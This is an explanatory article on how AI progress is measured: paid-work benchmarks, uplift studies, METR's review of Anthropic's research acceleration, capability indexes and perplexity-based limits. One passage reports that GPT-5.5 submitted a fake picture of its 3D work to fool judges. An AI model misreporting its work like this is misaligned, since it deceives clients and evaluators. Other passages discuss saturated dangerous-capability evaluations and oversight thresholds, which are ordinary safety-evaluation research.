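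Judging a research proposal takes less time than carrying it out, so a benchmark that tests judgment can include more examples. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

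Even that may overstate its judgment. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so the best model's result was at the edge of what luck can produce. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The rerun showed no progress, but the test is too small to detect gradual progress. It would take about 700 pairs to reliably distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65%, if their errors were independent.

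More pairs would reduce the noise, but the test would still measure only agreement with experts. A model that preferred an unfashionable proposal would be marked wrong even if that proposal later worked better. Someone would have to carry out both proposals to find out which was better.

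## Can paid work and research speed-ups serve as measures?

Several benchmarks give models open-ended jobs that professionals do for money and judge the results by whether a client would accept them. On one set of freelance projects, the best model's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Other researchers measure uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with an AI model than without it or with an older one. Uplift has no maximum score, but estimates vary widely with the method. Uplift estimates also matter for safety, because the strongest models now pass many of the tests once used to show that a model was too weak to be dangerous.

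### Freelance projects from brief to verdict

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork and range from architecture and animation to data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts their total value at more than $144,000, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Each one goes through four steps:

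1. The agent receives the client's brief and files. In the July 2026 round it also had 24 hours, a graphics processor and tools for operating a computer.
2. It delivers the finished work in the formats the client asked for, such as a 3D model or a video.
3. Human judges compare the delivery with a professional's work on the same project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.
4. The share of projects that pass is the agent's automation rate.

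The November scores in the table come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |
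| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each | about 50 of 240 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

Fable 5's run stopped early because of US export controls. Even if it had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest in July.

The index clearly separates the latest models. Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points is nearly five times its standard error. But the best rate rose by 25 points between July and November, and two more rises of that size would take it above 90%. The paid-work index could therefore be saturated by the summer of 2027, as earlier exams were.

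Better scaffolds and larger budgets also contributed to the rise. In July, a second agent acted as the client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back until it passed or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. If every Fable 5 project had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $930, more than the average freelancer charged. A client would also have had to sort the good deliveries from the bad ones.

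The Center for AI Safety tried unsuccessfully to replace its human judges with AI. 新智元 reports that the AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of its work, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The researchers had calibrated the AI judges on older AI models, so relying on them would have exaggerated progress as well as the scores.

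The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, even with human judges. In METR's study, software maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted, and taste matters at least as much in animation or architecture. Giving some of the briefs to a second group of freelancers would show what score a competent person gets.

### GDPval and GDPx

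OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's document with a human's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. At release, the best model scored just under 50%.

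Because ties count in the model's favour, a model that is only as good as the professionals can score above 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and the model won half of the others, for example, it would score 60%.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say in *GDPx* that GDPval is still the most popular general benchmark in companies' announcements of new models. They consider it badly inadequate for today's models because its tasks predate the common use of agents. This is fair criticism of the tasks, which mostly supply the necessary files and ask for a single deliverable, so a model can do well without finding missing information or correcting its course over many hours. But GDPval's release date is a weak argument by itself, since the Remote Labor Index appeared only a month later and tested agents from the start.

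Kan and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells research on the AI industry. Their own benchmark, GDPx, came out in November 2026 and covers eleven domains:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering, cybersecurity and biology
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- AI alignment, and AI systems that improve themselves

GDPx covers domains where its creators expect AI to earn the most money soon, and by design it leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Its score is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the whole economy AI could automate.

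The best model scores 12%. Claude Opus 5.5 is the best all-round model and leads in trading, hardware and chip design, while GPT-6 Astra leads in self-improvement and materials science. Almost every model scores exactly zero in finance and law, so we can't use those zeros to rank the models, as on FrontierMath Erdős.

Safety filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowers the totals of models such as Opus 5.5 and Astra. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three domains. They think Google's Gemini 4 Carbon probably leads in biology because its filters are weaker. A blocked task should count as a failure for a customer who needs biology work done, but as missing data for someone who wants to know what the model could do without the filter.

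SemiAnalysis made GDPx with 14 data companies and reserves part of its analysis for paying subscribers. Data suppliers stand to gain from a benchmark that shows large gaps in models' abilities, because AI developers may buy data to fill them. This incentive doesn't make the tasks unfair, but scores are low partly because GDPx's creators looked for tasks that current models rarely solve. Humanity's Last Exam similarly began with questions that models had failed.

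Epoch AI has less to sell and tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, report Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They argue that benchmarks run ahead of AI's economic effects partly because designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. The next round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

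Work that meets two thirds of the requirements may still save an employee most of a day, or it may take longer to repair than to redo. The score is the same in both cases, so researchers have to observe how people's output changes to find out which happened.

### Measuring people instead of models

METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people did before they had AI, on the tasks they do with it, and in the value of their work. These can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical researcher used to spend 10 hours a week making charts and 30 hours on everything else. AI now makes the charts ten times faster, so her old week would take 31 hours, a speed-up of 1.3. But she still spends 10 hours on charts and makes ten times as many. Without AI, this new week would take 130 hours instead of 40, so the speed-up on her new tasks is 3.25. The value of her work has probably grown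 much less than that, because she never considered most of the extra charts worth making.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimates of the gain in value from AI were 1.4 to 2 times, but METR had reasons to doubt that the true gain was so large. One reason for caution is METR's earlier experiment, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. Those data are from February to June 2025 and are far out of date as a measure of current tools.

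METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but came to distrust the results. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers are likely to be the ones who gain most from AI, so the experiment probably underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, so the researchers couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

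One solution is to compare a new model with an older one, so that every participant can use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

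That figure is for one task, and it depends on how progress slows over the day. Suppose the people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in the first 4.4 hours, and only to 20 by the end of the day. People with Fable 5 who reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours would have worked 1.8 times as fast, although their script would be only about a tenth faster than the other group's at that point. Both comparisons would be correct, so a study like this should publish the whole progress curve along with the ratio.

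The design's main advantage is that researchers can keep using it as new models replace the ones it tested. Once everybody uses Fable 5 or something better, researchers can compare the next model with Fable 5 and multiply the ratios. But each comparison adds error, and the task stops being useful when the script can't get any faster.

AI developers can afford to run such studies regularly. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour, and estimates the cost at around $10,000 per new model. Tests with experts in fields such as AI research or cybersecurity could cost ten times as much.

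Experiments on chosen tasks may not predict results in ordinary work. The export controls that interrupted Fable 5's freelance projects also cut off software developers' access to the model for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a study of that period by Yining Hua of Harvard. Hua compared 297 affected developers, most of whom went back to Opus 4.8, with 8,908 others. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3 that includes zero.

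This result need not contradict METR's pilot, because the two studies measure different things. If Fable 5 let a developer write the same code in half the time, the share of accepted code could stay the same. Hua's analysis of five model upgrades comes closer to measuring speed. Developers merged 2.4% more pull requests per week after an upgrade, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Hua suggests that developers may mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. METR's participants, by contrast, had a task on which a better model could keep finding improvements.

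Merged code is also a weak measure of good code. In Hua's data, the developer who wrote the pull request also merged it about 95% of the time, usually without approval from another account. The study is decent evidence that a model with a higher SWE-bench Pro score doesn't automatically lead to more finished work, but it doesn't rule out that the better model helped on hard tasks.

### How fast is research at Anthropic speeding up?

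Between August and October 2026, METR studied uplift across a whole company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team didn't test the unreleased models itself. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, they wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor had been 1.3 or 3.

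The published part of the evidence comes mainly from an internal index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The estimate changes a great deal with the method:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the benchmarks' difficulty | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

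Newer data have strengthened the case that the faster pace is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could explain the rise as a single jump with the Mythos models. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

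Employees feel a much larger speed-up in their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

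AI could be speeding people up twelvefold while only doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

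Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour if there is no extra computing for experiments. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times as much labour because later ideas are also harder to find.

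That is close to the employees' figure of 12, but the match is weak support for either number. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and METR treats the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. The result is also sensitive to the calculation's starting point. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast and methods contribute half of it, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes only about three times as much labour.

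### When a test can no longer rule out danger

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a certain kind of harm by showing that it fails tasks that causing the harm would require. Once the model passes all of those tasks, the argument no longer works, and the results don't show whether the model is dangerous. A saturated benchmark is an inconvenience for a company comparing products, but it leaves a safety evaluator without this evidence for an upper limit on what the model can do.

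Tests of whether models can automate AI research approached saturation early. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that all its evaluations of this ability were close to saturation. It also reported heavy users' estimates of their own speed-up, which had a median of 2x. METR's Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan in November 2025, suspected that these estimates were inflated, but said that Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration of research.

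METR (2026) soon had the same problem. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few hard tasks ready to use. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic had also supplied a little evidence of its own.

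By September, METR (2026) was relying primarily on information from Anthropic for its contribution to the Mythos 5.1 system card. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and METR's own tests only supplemented it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. Testing the finished model cannot answer the second question, because the answer is in the company's records.

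The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 again combines the two kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, relying mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

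Internal evidence can be better than a benchmark because it covers real research instead of a substitute for it, but it can also be very poor. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the report alone.

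Outsiders can see even less of the evidence in the later assessment. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor, but it means the most important evidence is also the most likely to stay secret. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its findings, though readers still had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

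The redactions matter because Anthropic's safety policy contains a numerical threshold. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The unpublished version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version.

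No available method can distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has since crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so whoever chooses the method can decide whether a rule set at exactly 2 takes effect. Anthropic could limit that discretion by fixing the method in advance and acting when the upper end of the estimate's interval reaches 2.

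## Can many tests be combined into one scale?

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. No single benchmark spans a wide enough range of ability to track that pace. MMLU can't distinguish between today's models, and FrontierMath couldn't have distinguished between those of 2022, which would have scored close to zero. A joint scale can cover both periods if enough models in between have been tested on both kinds of benchmark. Its rankings are fairly reliable, but the distances between models depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the scores. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking how well a model predicts text, a measure that involves no tasks.

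### From scores to a scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. It resembles item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, but it treats a whole benchmark as a single item. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

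A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models and three tests that each have a slope of 1.

| Capability | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 4 | Test of difficulty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
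| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

The first two models are 11 points apart on the easy test and 61 points apart on the middle one. The second and third are less than one point apart on the easy test, so a few badly worded questions could reverse their order.

Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common. Suppose the first model took only the easy test, the second took both the easy and middle tests, and the third took only the middle one. The second model's scores put it 5 units above the easy test and 1 unit above the middle one, so the middle test must be 4 units harder. The first model is 2 units above the easy test and the third is 4 units above the middle one, which puts the third model 6 units ahead of the first. We already know the slopes in this example, but in practice researchers have to estimate them too, so each benchmark needs results from several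 models.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit, so the rise in capability over time is a result, not an assumption.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI stretches and shifts its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Some of the data Epoch AI published with an early version of the index show how the tests overlap. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, OTIS Mock AIME competition problems, and the FrontierMath column covers its first three tiers.

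| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 connects the first test with the second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet connects the second with the third. Each link is weak alone, because it is hard to tell from a score of 1% how far a model's ability is below the test's difficulty. The tests can still be combined into one scale because many other models and tests fill the gaps.

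### The top of the scale still needs hard tests

Combining tests doesn't remove the problem of saturation. On a 200-question test with a slope of 1, going from 100 correct answers to 101 raises a model's estimated capability by 0.02 units, while going from 198 to 199 raises it by 0.7. One error in the answer key can therefore considerably change the estimate for a model with a near-perfect score. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% before fitting.

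Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for things such as guessing. So it couldn't place a new model that scored above 90% on every benchmark.

New hard tests solve this only gradually. When a test is new, nearly all models score close to zero on it, so their scores provide little information about how difficult it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The estimate improves once some models score in the middle of the range, but by then the test may soon be saturated.

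How long a benchmark stays useful depends partly on its slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress at the frontier converts to roughly 13 points a year. At that pace, ARC-AGI would be in its useful range for about a year and WeirdML for more than two and a half. However, WeirdML's shallower slope also means that it separates two similar models less sharply.

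The uncertainty in the top models' values can be large compared with the differences people care about. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a value of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about seven points, or half a year of progress at the earlier pace. Values can also change after publication, because all the models are fitted together and a new score for one may shift the others. Only the two anchor models stay fixed, and their intervals are zero by definition.

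### What the index has been good for

The scale lets researchers study periods longer than the life of any one test. Epoch AI combined it with data on training compute and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The index also tracks METR's time horizons fairly closely. According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

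Ho and colleagues also wanted to detect early if AI began speeding up its own development. In simulations, their method reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Real data are harder to interpret because new kinds of tests tend to appear alongside new kinds of models.

Epoch AI has since found one acceleration in the real data. The best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted several curves to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of an acceleration.

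Anthropic's internal version includes the company's own unpublished benchmarks as well as public ones, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The unpublished tests may help at the top of the scale, where few public tests are hard enough, but outsiders can't check them.

In April 2026, the internal index jumped. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* reads values of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart, though only two months separate the models. The size of the acceleration depends greatly on where one assumes that it began:

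| Assumed start | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio reflects one unusual model more than a rate of progress. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above it. At the old pace, Mythos Preview was about five months early and Opus 4.7 was roughly on time. By October, METR had more models to work with, and its main estimate was a factor of 1.9.

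### Are ten points always ten points?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis, who also objects to time horizons, argues that these equal steps come from the formula rather than the data.

On the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count for about one and a half times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a line of this kind, and Lewis notes that it fitted the scores as well as the curve did: each accounted for about 87% of the variation. We therefore can't tell from the scores which steps are equal.

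Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. Even replacing each model's index value with its rank would barely change the overall picture, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress. A company could make progress look faster by releasing ten small upgrades instead of one large one, because each would add a place to the ranking.

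He is more worried that the tests change along with the models, because designers choose tasks that separate current models. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new tests that suit them, covering mathematics, coding and multi-step work. The index may then have tilted towards what the new models did best, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would come from the change of tests. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, which fits this explanation.

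Lewis acknowledges that the shallow slopes on the old tests don't establish that the scale is distorted. Most of the scores come from recent models, which are near the ceiling on those tests, and this could also make the slopes look shallow. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in mathematics tests alone and in time horizons. Lewis replies that both of these measures also combine older, easier tasks with newer, harder ones, so they could have the same distortion. WeirdML is the only measure that shows no acceleration, and it is a single test.

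Researchers could help settle this by writing easier versions of the new tests, such as short tasks for agents, on which models from 2023 could score about half. Most of those models would score near zero on the current versions. With the easier versions, researchers could follow the same abilities across 2024 without switching to a different kind of test partway through.

Comparing the two indexes supports Lewis's general point. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists Anthropic's values for several older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-4.5 about 137 on both indexes. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and 144 in the early Epoch AI data. The step from GPT-4.5 to o3 is thus 12 points on Anthropic's index and about 8 on Epoch AI's, presumably because the two use different tests.

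Epoch AI's best reply is that an index value can be converted into expected scores on particular tests, whether or not the index's steps are equal. Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores, averaged over benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so predicting new ones would be a harder test. Still, a customer who knows a model's index value can make a reasonable guess about its score on a benchmark the model hasn't been tested on.

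That defence works better for comparisons between models than for claims about speed. Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on the size of the steps on the scale, which is where the assumptions matter most. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied a great deal depending on the assumptions about the benchmarks' difficulty.

### One ability or several?

A single number works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their capability values predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. In a later analysis, Epoch AI described benchmark scores as general capability plus a second dimension, which it nicknamed "Claudiness".

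Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics tests as you would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Because the method scales every domain to the general index, a higher score in mathematics than in software doesn't mean the model is better at mathematics in any absolute sense.

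A single scale fits worst when it includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A scale that gives each test one difficulty can't show the puzzles as easier than the science questions for people but harder for models.

One extension of the index, from late August 2026, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, and each benchmark draws on them in different proportions. People take part as nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts. The benchmarks most closely tied to each ability suggested its name:

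| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, because nobody had tested the best models |

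The four abilities predict left-out scores much better than one does, which is good evidence that the differences are real. The exact positions are less certain because the data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, the calculation kept producing different sets of abilities. It therefore had to include the assumptions that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even with them, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

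Humans may have already lost their lead in fluid intelligence. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two of the three tests most closely tied to that ability. The third, VPCT, consists of visual puzzles.

A single score loses fairly little information when used to track models from similar developers over time. But someone deciding whether a model can replace a person in a particular job needs a separate score for each ability, because an average can hide the model's lack of a skill the job requires.

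### Measuring prediction instead of tasks

Language models learn first by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the *n* tokens that actually occur probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

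Suppose a text begins with "the" and continues "dog chased the cat", and each word is one token. Two hypothetical models give the words these probabilities:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 12.5% | 25% |
| chased | 25% | 50% |
| the | 50% | 80% |
| cat | 25% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.39 | 0.69 |

On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and Model B as if it were choosing between two. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

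In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict data, and that developers should compare progress by how well their models do this. He published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) gives log-perplexities of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model.

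In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could explain part of the pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and log-perplexity rises even if the model is just as good. If uncorrected, the change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord also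 suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks because it needs no answer key, can register small improvements, and hasn't saturated. But you can't tell from a low value what a model can do. 新智元 quotes Pachocki as saying he doesn't know which abilities will come with still lower values, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

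### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on how capable AI may become and to have safeguards in place before each further step. They suggest perplexity as the measure.

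Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with his company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage lists the figures for four of OpenAI's models:

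| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is 22 points higher on the index. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss, while their index values rose from 130 to 140.

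These figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. They also come from a period when OpenAI made most of its progress after pretraining. Its models' log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a chart of it would have missed nearly three years of rapid improvement. Pretraining has contributed much more in 2026, so the measure may be more informative now. That could change again, especially if a limit gave developers a reason to shift their effort elsewhere.

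Kaplan expects this response. He thinks a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. The pause would then delay the next model without making the eventual jump any smaller.

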